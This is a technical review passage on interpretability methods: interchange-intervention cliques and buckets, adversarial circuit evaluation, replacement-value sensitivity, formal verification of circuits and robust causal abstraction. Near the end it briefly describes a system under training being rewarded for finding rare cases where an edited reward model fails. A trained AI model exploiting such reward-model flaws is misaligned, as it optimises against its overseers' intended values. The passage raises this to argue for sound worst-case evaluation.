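With hundreds of inputs, a table of sources and bases is too large to read cell by cell. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the swap results to sort the inputs. They look for a set of inputs on which a high-level model is almost always right, then ask what distinguishes these inputs from the rest.

Two inputs are interchange-consistent if swaps between them give the output the high-level model predicts, with either input as the base and the other as the source. If the high-level model has several variables, this has to hold for each of them. We can represent this as a graph, with a point for every input and a line joining each consistent pair. The high-level model is right about every swap within a set of inputs exactly when all the points in the set are joined to one another, which makes the set a clique.

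The small Boolean network has eight inputs and therefore 28 pairs. With inputs written in the order ABC, the four swaps that fail under the (p, q) alignment have 001 or 101 as the base and 010 or 011 as the source. The graph connects the other 24 pairs, and its largest cliques are two sets of six inputs. One leaves out 010 and 011, which suggests that the alignment fails for one realisation. The other leaves out 001 and 101, which suggests that it fails in certain contexts. We can't choose between these descriptions from the graph, because a missing line doesn't show which input was the base.

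The share of consistent pairs is also a stricter score than IIA, because a pair is consistent only if the swaps in both directions succeed. If a share c of the pairs is consistent, the accuracy over swaps between different inputs is between c and (1 + c)/2. In the Boolean network, 86% of pairs are consistent and 93% of these swaps succeed, which is the upper limit because each inconsistent pair fails in only one direction.

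Even a perfect clique tests only outputs. Méloux and colleagues point out that a network can have perfect IIA while its intermediate variables violate the high-level model.

### The first clique searches

The idea is older than the 2026 method. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used the kind of entailment task described earlier, with 2,678 sentence pairs, each differing by one word. "Dance" entails "move", but "not" reverses the direction, so "not move" entails "not dance". The paper's high-level model computes the relation between the two differing words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

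They considered 36 places where BERT might store this relation, ran a sample of swaps at each, and picked the most promising one. They then ran about seven million swaps there, covering every pair of examples. A greedy search found cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Each example has two differing words, one more specific than the other. The clique of 98 was not a random selection, as it included only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words.

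These cliques are small compared with the dataset, but chance can't plausibly explain them. Geiger and colleagues calculated that if each pair of examples had a 50% chance of being consistent, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

An idle unit would do much better than chance, though, because it passes whenever both examples have the same relation. The researchers used every sentence pair in both orders, so each relation occurs in exactly half of the examples. If BERT answered everything correctly, an idle unit would produce a clique of 1,339 examples, more than thirteen times the size of the best one they found.

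They saw this problem and required a clique to contain both relations. Their search first discarded examples with too few successful swaps that changed the output, then looked for a clique among the rest.

A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) kept this safeguard in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which studied harder sentences with quantifiers such as "every" and "no". They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, ran a million swaps per location, and looked for the largest clique with at least one "impactful" pair, meaning a pair in which the swap should change the output. BERT had sizeable cliques for almost every variable they tested. An older kind of network, which got 46% of the answers right compared with BERT's 88%, had much smaller ones.

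One impactful pair is enough to rule out an idle unit, but it is a weak test of the clique as a whole. If 99 of 100 examples share one value and the last has another, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs test a change of value. A clique can therefore be large mostly because many of its inputs share a value.

### Different high-level models for different inputs

A clique search also has the opposite weakness, because one failed swap disqualifies a pair of inputs, however well both do in swaps with other inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call the test too rigid for this reason. They also question what an IIA of 70% shows, since the high-level model could be mostly right or completely misleading about the network.

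Their solution is to let the high-level model vary with the input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. Several high-level models fit this task, and which one describes the network at a given layer depends on what it has already added up. One model has a variable for X alone, another for X + Y, and so on up to the total.

With alignments from DAS, the models that keep the numbers separate work well up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the model that keeps just the total works. In between, each of the more informative models is partly accurate, and the X + Y model does better than those for the other two partial sums, probably because the network processes its input from left to right and so has access to X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

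To assign inputs to models, Pîslar and colleagues score each pair of inputs 0, .5 or 1, depending on whether the swap works in neither direction, one or both. For each high-level model, they build the largest set of inputs they can find whose pairs have an average score above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest of these sets to its model, then repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs still unassigned at the end go to a trivial model whose only variable is the final answer. This model is always accurate, but it does not describe how the network computes that answer. They define the strength of the combined model as the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

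High-level models cover fewer inputs when they must be more accurate. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluates 64 logical expressions. When every swap within a set had to succeed, single high-level models covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When 80% accuracy was enough, every model covered all the inputs alone, so combining them brought no benefit.

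These graphs include every possible input, so there are no new inputs to which the sets must generalise. But the scores count only swaps within a set. Dividing 64 inputs into two sets of 32 leaves 992 of the 2,016 pairs inside a set, so the evaluation omits slightly more than half of all pairs. A combined model can have perfect accuracy by this measure even if every swap between the two sets fails.

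### Searching for nearly consistent sets

Li and colleagues return to the clique but relax it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap can't be due to an ordinary mistake.
2. Find an alignment, with DAS or by copying a whole state. If its IIA is nearly perfect, the high-level model may already be good enough, and if it is near chance, the alignment is probably worthless. The method is for the cases in between.
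3. Run the swaps between all pairs, in both directions, and draw the graph. Starting from one of the ten best-connected inputs, keep adding whichever input leaves the highest share of consistent pairs, as long as the share stays at 98% or more. Do this for all ten starting points, keep the largest set as a "bucket", and repeat with the remaining inputs if necessary. Whatever is left at the end forms the last bucket.
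4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to.

The classifier uses either hand-labelled properties or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The 98% threshold stops a few stray failures from breaking up an otherwise coherent set, but it also admits inputs that don't belong. Suppose the search has found a perfect clique of 99 inputs, and the best remaining candidate is inconsistent with every one of them. Adding it gives 4,851 consistent pairs out of 4,950, which is exactly 98%, so the search accepts it. One input in a bucket of 100 can therefore be inconsistent with all the others, which is about the rate of the bad realisation in the earlier example with 100 realisations. Listing the members by their number of inconsistent pairs would reveal such an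 input and requires no further swaps.

The search also uses the threshold to select high-scoring buckets, so a high score inside a bucket isn't evidence in itself. If a fair coin decided whether each pair among 512 inputs was consistent, we should still expect about 76 sets of 13 inputs in which every pair is consistent. Better evidence comes from the size of the bucket and from whether the same description picks out inputs that work outside the sample. The classifier in step 4 makes the second check possible, and Li and colleagues include it to check that the buckets aren't an artefact of one finite graph. But the check is complete only if somebody uses the classifier to select new inputs and then runs the swaps on them, because predicting the bucket labels correctly is a weaker result.

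### A logic task with a known answer

In the first experiment, GPT-2 small reads six tokens and says whether a formula about them is true. The formula has three conditions, o₁, o₂ and o₃, each of which says that two of the tokens match or that they differ, and each is true about half the time. With o₄ standing for "o₁ and o₂", the correct output is

o₅ = o₄ or o₃.

The network was trained only on inputs and correct outputs, and got 99.7% of test cases right. It could have learned a different formula that gives the same results, such as "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)".

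Li and colleagues deliberately started with an oversimplified high-level model whose only variable was o₅. DAS found an almost perfect alignment at the end of the network's computation and a weaker one earlier, with an IIA of about .78. When they sorted the inputs into two buckets by the results at the earlier location, o₄ was false for every input in the main bucket and true for every input in the other. Swaps usually worked within a bucket but often failed between buckets.

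They conclude that the location tracks o₃, which equals o₅ when o₄ is false. A short calculation supports this. If the location held only o₃, a swap would fail when the source has o₃ false and the two inputs differ on o₄. That happens with probability 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%, which gives an IIA of .81. The measured IIA is close to this and far from the .53 expected from an idle unit. The calculation also predicts the two buckets, with three quarters of the inputs in the main one.

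However, the high IIA in the bucket where o₄ is true is not evidence that the alignment works. Because o₄ makes o₅ true for every input there, no swap should change the output, and an idle unit would pass every time. In the main bucket, o₅ is true for about half of the inputs, so half of the swaps should change the output, and an idle unit would fail those.

In a second round, they added o₄ to the high-level model and examined a location where the alignment for o₄ was only partly successful. o₁ was false throughout the main bucket, and they infer from this that o₄ should be split into o₁ and o₂. But whenever o₁ is false, o₄ is false too, so here an idle unit would pass the *main* bucket. Any evidence that the location carries something useful has to come from the other bucket or from swaps between the two buckets.

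Geiger and colleagues guarded against this in 2020 and 2021 by requiring pairs in which the output should change. Li and colleagues cite both papers, but their search doesn't include this requirement. It would be easy to restore, and a better version would report accuracy on those pairs separately for each bucket, because a few of them could fail unnoticed under a 98% threshold.

Their overall conclusion about the network still seems right. When they searched for alignments of the individual conditions, they found o₃ and o₁ at the same two locations where the alignments for o₅ and o₄ had partly worked. We would expect this if the network computes "o₁ and o₂" first and then combines it with o₃. This evidence doesn't depend on the buckets, although the buckets suggested where to look.

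### Languages of cities

The problem is more serious in the experiment on factual recall. Li and colleagues used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity in a language model without disturbing the others. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and chose the language spoken in a city as the attribute to change. If Paris's language is successfully swapped in for San Francisco's, the model should complete "People in San Francisco speak" with "French" and give the same answers as before about San Francisco's time zone or continent.

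They trained the alignment with a variant of DAS that rewards both properties, using five examples about language for every one about another attribute. On held-out cities, the IIA was just 14.3%, and only about 10% of pairs were consistent.

The search nevertheless found two buckets with an IIA of about 98% each. One consisted almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking cities. The remaining cities formed a third bucket with a very low IIA. An SAE-based classifier predicted an input's bucket with 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues describe the alignment as highly faithful for these two languages but failing across languages.

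"Highly faithful" overstates the 98% result within the English bucket. If Sydney replaces Chicago, the answer should be "English" before and after, so an idle unit would get every such swap right. The result therefore shows only that these swaps rarely disrupt the answer. The rest of the graph also looks much as it would for an idle unit. Suppose a quarter of the cities are English-speaking and a fifth are Spanish-speaking. Pairs within these two languages would then make up just over 10% of all pairs, enough to account for all the consistent ones. An overall IIA of 14.3% would require fewer than one in twenty of the other swaps to succeed.

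The training objective makes this outcome less surprising. A subspace with no effect on the output gets a perfect score for leaving the other attributes alone, so training can push the method towards such a subspace when language is hard to separate from country. Li and colleagues come close to this explanation when they say that the alignment isolates language only by collapsing the representation of language itself. The buckets help diagnose the failure here, and 14.3% summarises the alignment more fairly than 98%.

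The classifier doesn't help with this problem. It guards against buckets that arise by chance, but buckets of cities with the same language would generalise perfectly to new cities even if the swap did nothing, because a new English-speaking city also has "English" as its answer.

### Retrieving a name from a list

The most convincing of the three experiments concerns entity binding, or how a language model tracks which things in a text belong together. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked who filled one of the containers. The model answered correctly more than 98% of the time.

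The usual explanation is that the model works out the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name at that position. To test this, a researcher can copy the model's state at the last word of one prompt (the source) into another (the base). If the source asks about its third statement, the model should now give the name from the base's third statement.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already shown that this works only some of the time. With 20 statements, position determined the answer almost completely when the source question was about the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, so a plot of this share against position is U-shaped. Many of the other answers came from statements near the predicted one, as if the model represented the position only imprecisely.

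They propose two more mechanisms that help in the middle. Their example has a base that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. After the swap, the possible answers are:

- "jam", if the model uses the source's position, since Ann is second in the source and jam is second in the base (the positional mechanism)
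- "ale", if it looks up the person in the source's question, since Ann loves ale in the base (the lexical mechanism)
- "pie", if it follows a pointer to the source's answer (the reflexive mechanism).

All three differ from "tea", the answer without a swap. The swap copies a whole state, which can carry all of these signals at once, so one realisation of "second position" also contains a particular person and a particular answer.

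The pointer is useful because the model reads from left to right. If the question is who loves tea, the model can't have stored "tea" with "Tim" when it read "Tim", because "tea" came later. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model relies mostly on the pointer when the answer comes first in its statement, and mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last.

They also checked that the pointer isn't the answer itself. They changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word that appeared nowhere in the base. Copying the state at the usual layer didn't make the model output "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier state therefore seems to contain a reference that the model can resolve only if the word is in the base.

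A high-level model that combined the three mechanisms matched the network's distribution over answers with an average similarity of .95, where 1 means identical. The combined model scored only .85 when it used an exact position instead of a blurred one. A model that used only an exact position scored .44, which is worse than the .50 for guessing evenly among all the statements. Similar patterns appeared across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

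This result improves the high-level model substantially, but it doesn't show that realisations agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each combination of three positions, one per mechanism, and averaged the resulting distributions before comparing them with the high-level model. Two swaps with the same three positions could therefore give quite different answers without lowering the .95.

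Li and colleagues recovered the U shape without specifically looking for it. They ran every swap among 512 prompts and found that 24% of pairs were consistent. With the statements numbered from 0 to 9, the well-explained bucket consisted mainly of prompts asking about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the other bucket mainly of prompts asking about positions 3 to 8.

They then trained classifiers to predict the bucket of unseen prompts and measured how well swaps work in the selected sets. Selecting by position gave an IIA of 90%, with 81% of pairs consistent, while selecting by SAE features gave an IIA of 98%, with 97% consistent. Position is therefore only a rough guide to where the explanation works, and the model's activations contain a better one.

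These figures are also well above what an idle unit would score. If the four positions are equally common, the two inputs concern the same position in a quarter of the pairs. An idle unit would pass only those pairs, so its IIA would be 25%, compared with the 90% reported here. The result for the set chosen by SAE features would also be above the idle unit's score if that set contains a similar mix of positions.

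The graph does not show whether failures come from the source or the base, and only a dependence on the source is a failure of realisation independence. Suppose a swap succeeds exactly when the source is one of a favoured 49% of prompts, whatever the base. A pair is then consistent only if both prompts are favoured, which happens for 0.49², or 24%, of pairs. If success instead depended only on the base, with the same 49% favoured, the graph would be identical.

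The U-shaped curve suggests that the source matters, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged their results by the position that the source supplies. But the base probably matters too. Each prompt in the later experiment has ten people, whose names come from a pool of 20. If the names are drawn at random, the person in the source's answer will appear in only about half of the bases, and a pointer to that person can compete with the position only in those bases.

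The figures that Li and colleagues report suggest that it is worth checking which input is the source when a swap fails. For every 100 pairs in the set selected by position, about 20 of the 200 swaps fail, and these failures are spread over about 19 pairs. If both figures cover the same pairs, nearly all the broken pairs fail in only one direction. Li and colleagues record only whether both directions succeeded, so their graph can't show which input was the source in a failed swap. Pîslar and colleagues give half a point when only one direction fails, but the score doesn't show which one. Keeping each swap's result in a table of sources and bases would show this without any extra swaps.

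A map of failures also depends on the prompt format. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the statements, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except at the first statement. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a related effect in Gemma models that track the contents of boxes. Removing an object from one box also made the model less likely to name objects in other boxes, and this effect depended on position. The dependence on position mostly vanished when the prompt began with two worked examples. A classifier trained on ten short statements may therefore select the wrong inputs in a longer text, or in the same text with examples added.

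## Searches for the worst case

A random sample can easily miss a rare failure, even when it is much larger than the 30 draws discussed earlier. If failing cases have probability w, n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − w)^n, which is about 5% for w = .001 and 3,000 draws. Someone who doesn't know w can't tell how many draws are enough, and a failure with probability 0 under the sampling distribution never turns up. A claim about the worst case therefore needs either a search aimed at failures or a proof that covers every case in some region.

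The formula also assumes independent draws. Experimenters often combine every base with every source, which makes a sample look larger than it is. Combining 1,000 bases with 1,000 sources gives a million swaps, but if failures occur only for one kind of base, which is drawn with probability .001, the chance that none of the million swaps includes such a base is .999^1000, or about 37%.

### The extremes of a million pairs

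A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that supposedly suffices for a task. To test whether it does, researchers run the network on one input (the clean input) and replace the signals from everything outside the circuit with those from another input (the corrupted input). If the circuit suffices, the output should stay the same.

Under this claim, the excluded parts have a single high-level value, "irrelevant", and every state they can be in is a realisation of it. The clean input is the context. When the network runs normally, the excluded parts are in the state that the clean input produces, which is also one of these realisations. Comparing the circuit's output with the full network's output is therefore a same-value swap, in which any two inputs give the excluded parts the same value.

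Most tests of circuits had reported averages. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined how far three published circuits, each for a different task, can disagree with the full network. In the first task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the recipient's name. In the second, it completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. In the third, a four-layer network names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task, they ran all million pairings of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full network's output distribution and the circuit's.

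| Task | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

If the network is certain of its answer, a divergence of D (with natural logarithms) means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of e^−D. For the name task, this probability would be about 0.6% at the mean divergence and less than one in a million at the maximum. The circuit therefore matches the network poorly even on average, and the extremes are mainly useful for suggesting where to look for the cause.

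In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted input, a function whose parameters included "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", a word that didn't occur in the clean input. This one realisation clearly fails in many contexts, but it barely affects the mean. As one of 1,000 corrupted inputs, it can contribute at most about .012 to the mean of 3.91.

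The pattern in the name task is harder to interpret. The worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace, and when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all million pairs by object, pairs with these two objects had especially bad results in the highest percentiles. The researchers suggest that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But four of the ten worst pairs involved a basketball. In all ten, the right answer was a woman's name and the corrupted sentence contained only men's names, so the names may matter as much as the object. Grouping the pairs by the sex of the names would help settle this.

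In the year task, the worst pairs combined a late year such as 1694 with a corrupted year ending in 01. Few endings are valid after 94 and nearly all are valid after 01, so the two output distributions are bound to differ a lot if the corrupted year has any influence. But the circuit's top answer matched the network's in all ten cases, so a large divergence may not matter to someone who only cares about the top answer.

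The pairs were random and nothing steered them towards failure, so the limits of sampling apply even though the paper calls its method adversarial. The paper gives a formula for the number of independent draws needed to bound a percentile. With 1,282 draws, for example, the sample's 96th percentile is at or above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. Because the million pairs aren't independent, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 draws, which lowers that probability to about 92%. No number of draws gives a similar bound on the maximum without further assumptions. The sentences in the name task also mention only eight different objects, so the experiment can't reveal a failure that occurs only with other objects.

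The paper proposes building worst-case measures into automated searches for circuits. Later researchers have examined whether the scores that guide these searches depend on the replacement values, and whether a proof can be used instead of sampling.

### Dependence on the replacement values

Researchers sometimes replace each excluded signal with its average over many inputs, or with zero, instead of using a corrupted input. If the excluded parts were irrelevant, the choice of replacement would make no difference. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this choice affects which of two circuits looks better.

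They compared circuits of equal size in pairs. They scored each circuit using its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the full network on 100 prompts. They also measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, as the share of answers that matched the full network's (or, in the year task, the share that were valid). For this second measurement, the replacement values always came from other prompts. A score misranks a pair if the circuit with the worse behaviour gets the better score.

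The circuits came from four automated search methods. Four of the tasks, including the three above, used pretrained language models, and ten used small networks built to contain a known mechanism. The table gives the share of pairs that the score misranked.

| Replacement values | Pretrained models | Networks with a known mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| From other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
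| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The circuits and their measured behaviour were the same in every row, so the differences must come from the replacement values. But these figures don't show that zeros are the worst choice in general, because the test of behaviour used values from other prompts, which favoured scores that also used them.

The replacement values that mislead most also depend on the task, so a researcher who tries only one kind could be wrongly reassured. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some parts of published circuits for others and compared the originals with the altered versions. In the name task, the score misranked 33.9% of these pairs with averages and 3.9% with zeros. In the year task, it misranked 1.7% with averages and 55.6% with zeros.

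The misrankings behind the 18.0% in the first row were small. When the score misranked a pair there, the preferred circuit's behaviour was only one or two percentage points worse on average, depending on the search method. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values for each, one point is three answers out of 300, so chance could account for many of these cases. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the altered circuits in the year task, where following the score with zeros made behaviour about 25 points worse on average.

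Geng and colleagues then selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the excluded signals to their normal values, without changing the circuits. They tried up to 50 selections of signals for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. For 60 pairs, the smallest selections were enough. These restored the signals at only about 5% of the places where replaced signals entered, so a few signals can decide which circuit looks better. However, 50 attempts give many chances to find a reversal, so a useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often the worse circuit then scores better.

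A score computed with either zeros or averages as replacements tests a single realisation. A score that uses many corrupted inputs covers more realisations but averages over them. Scoring each circuit with several kinds of replacement and reporting the worst result would be more informative, though realisations outside the sample could still be worse.

### Proofs over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural-network verifier to check infinitely many replacement values at once. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region. It computes bounds that enclose every output the network can produce from that region. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition always holds, it splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again.

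Write G(x) for the full network's output on an input x, and C(x, a) for the output when the circuit runs on x and the excluded parts have the values a. Hadad and colleagues call the circuit patching-robust at x if

|C(x, a) − G(x)| ≤ δ

for every a that the excluded parts take on some input z in the region. In the experiments, the outputs compared are the network's scores for the correct class, or its numerical prediction if the task has no classes. To check the condition, they join two copies of the network. One copy runs normally on z, which can be anything in the region. The other runs on x and takes the values of its excluded parts from the first copy. The verifier then bounds the second copy's output for all z together.

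This bounds the worst-case distance, where a is the realisation and x is the context. Any two replacement values from the region therefore have effects within 2δ of each other, as with the 2α bound.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the whole network and tried removing one part at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier proved the condition. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a test that needed less computation and used only zeros or only averages, then checked the resulting circuits with the verifier.

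| Network | Parts in the network | Robust, found with zeros | Robust, found with averages | Average size of certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 |
| Runway images | 8 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction and are about as large as the others. The percentages leave out cases in which the verifier timed out, which made up 31% of cases for the everyday-objects network, 12% for the digits network and less than 7% for the other two.

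The main limitation is scale. The digit network has about 10,000 parameters, while GPT-2 small has over 100 million. Finding a certified circuit took an average of three minutes to an hour and a half, depending on the network, while the faster tests took less than a second. Each circuit applies to a batch of only three images. For everyday objects, the certified circuits keep an average of 65.6 of 72 parts, so the proof covers replacing only about six.

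The region is also small, containing only images in which every pixel is close to its value in the test image (within .01 for the digits). The excluded parts therefore receive signals from nearly the same image, whereas a corrupted input in a language task can be a different sentence. When Hadad and colleagues reduced the limit to .005, the certified digit circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons, compared with 19.9 for circuits found with zeros. This makes sense, because replacing a signal with a nearly identical one does little damage. When they raised the limit to .05, the certified circuits grew to 23.2 neurons, and only 1.2% of the circuits found with zeros were robust.

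A proof of this kind therefore covers every point in a small region, while the million pairs in the language tasks are a sparse sample from a much wider one. A circuit with such a proof could still fail badly with signals from another image, and a circuit that does well on the sample could still fail at a point between the sampled ones.

A second guarantee keeps the replacement values at zero and lets the clean image vary over a region, so it covers contexts instead of realisations. It held for between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits that had passed a test on the original images alone, depending on the network. The verifier can also check both guarantees together, and this combined check comes closest to the worst-case distance that Beckers and colleagues define.

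### The worst environment

Felekis and colleagues look for the worst distribution of contexts rather than the worst single context. They call a distribution of contexts an environment, and they use the worst one to learn an abstraction map that should keep working when conditions change. In their models, each variable is a function of its causes plus random noise, and the environment is the distribution of the noise. The abstraction map is a matrix, T, that multiplies the low-level state.

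Since they have only a sample of the noise, they consider every environment within a chosen distance ε of that sample. The distance is a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares each movement of probability before averaging and takes the square root at the end. The noise in the low-level and high-level models can shift separately, each within its own limit. They then choose T to minimise

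max over ρ of Σ q(i) e(ρ, i), summing over i,

where ρ is an environment within the limits, e(ρ, i) is the abstraction error of the low-level intervention i in that environment, and q(i) is the probability of i. The algorithm alternates between two steps. One shifts the noise, within the limits, to increase the error, and the other adjusts T to reduce it. With ε = 0 this is ordinary training on the sample. As ε grows, it approaches the requirement that the abstraction hold in every environment.

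One of their theorems helps in choosing ε. It gives a distance within which the true environment lies with a stated probability, provided that extreme noise is sufficiently rare. With more than two variables, this distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d is the number of variables in the larger model. With six variables, halving the distance takes 64 times as much data. Another theorem bounds the largest average error that T can have within the limits:

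worst average error ≤ Σ q(i) (m(i) + r_H + k r_L)², summing over i.

Here m(i) is the size of the mismatch for intervention i on the original sample, r_L and r_H are the largest total shifts allowed in the low-level and high-level noise, and k is the largest factor by which T can stretch a difference. The guarantee is therefore weaker when T magnifies small differences between low-level states, much as a large magnification factor weakens Proposition 5.2 of Beckers and colleagues.

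On simulated problems with linear equations, ordinary training did slightly better when the test data resembled the training data, and the robust method did better as Felekis and colleagues added more noise. On heavily contaminated data from battery manufacturing, the robust method had an error of 297 and ordinary training 320, a small difference given standard deviations of roughly 150. On images of coloured digits, the robust method had an error of 215, the best competing method 471 and ordinary training about 22,200. A smaller ε than the theorem recommended reduced the robust method's error on the digits to 48, but this was the value that performed best in that setting. These figures are all averages over interventions and test samples, so they show that the robust method does better after a shift but don't measure its worst case.

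The objective takes the maximum over environments only, and changing the environment may not expose a bad realisation. The three systems compared earlier had the same full average but different worst cases. In each of them, the absolute error averaged over the realisations is .01 in every context. No change of environment can raise it, so a robust average can't distinguish these systems either. Replacing the sum over interventions with a maximum would distinguish them, but Felekis and colleagues use the average because it is easier to compute.

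A change of environment can alter how often each realisation occurs if the model treats the choice of realisation as a background variable, as projected abstractions do. The maximum would then cover these changes in frequency, but only those within ε, so a realisation that is rare in the sample could still have little effect on the maximum.

### States that the system never reaches

All worst-case measures are open to the objection that the worst case may never happen. A search for large errors doesn't favour realistic states, so it may return a neural state as unlikely as a room with one superheated corner. The objection applies to swaps even when every replacement value comes from a real input, because swaps can combine signals that no single input produces together. Geng and colleagues point out that a signal that is natural in its own prompt can still disrupt a circuit processing a different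 prompt.

The original studies of the three language circuits paired their inputs more carefully. In the name task, for example, the corrupted sentence had the same place and object as the clean one and differed only in the names. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated their own experiment with such matched pairs, the results improved considerably.

| Task | Mean, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Largest, any pair | Largest, matched pairs |
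|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 5.15 | .59 | 14.64 | 8.83 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 1.38 | 12.07 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | .08 | 5.31 | .60 |

In the name task, matching reduced the mean disagreement by almost 90% but the maximum by only 40%. The objection therefore largely holds for the average, most of which came from mismatched pairs, but much less for the extremes. In all ten of the matched pairs with the most disagreement, the circuit named the giver instead of the recipient, while the full network got the answer right. In the year task, matching removed nearly all of the disagreement, including the extremes.

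The paper also defends the unmatched pairs. According to the published explanation of the name circuit, the network works out the recipient from the names alone, so the place and the object should make no difference. The argument seems fair, because calling the object irrelevant implies that changing it will have no effect, and an unmatched pair tests that prediction. A failure refutes the explanation as stated, but it doesn't show that the network itself will ever misbehave.

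Rare states can also matter more than their frequency suggests, because optimisation may make them more common. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a reward model, a network that scores another system's behaviour during training. Suppose someone edits the reward model to bring it closer to human values, but the edit fails in a few unusual cases. Training rewards the other system for finding any such case that earns a high score, so a failure that was rare among ordinary inputs can become common. They acknowledge that this is speculative for circuits, but it is a good reason not to weight failures by their past frequency when something is optimising against the network.

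The method of Hadad and colleagues partly answers the objection, because it allows only replacement values that the excluded parts take on some input z in the region. This rules out zeros if the network never produces them, but it still allows new combinations of values, since the excluded values come from z while the circuit runs on x.

One of their theorems depends on such combinations. It gives conditions under which removing parts one at a time leaves a circuit from which no further set of parts can be removed without breaking the guarantee. One condition is that any mixture of signals from different inputs in the region must be a state that some input in the region produces. Many networks will violate this condition, as the small Boolean network does with its two copies of B.

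A researcher who reports a worst case should describe the state in which it occurred and how close any real input comes to producing that state, because states that no real input can produce matter more for editing a network than for explaining its ordinary behaviour.
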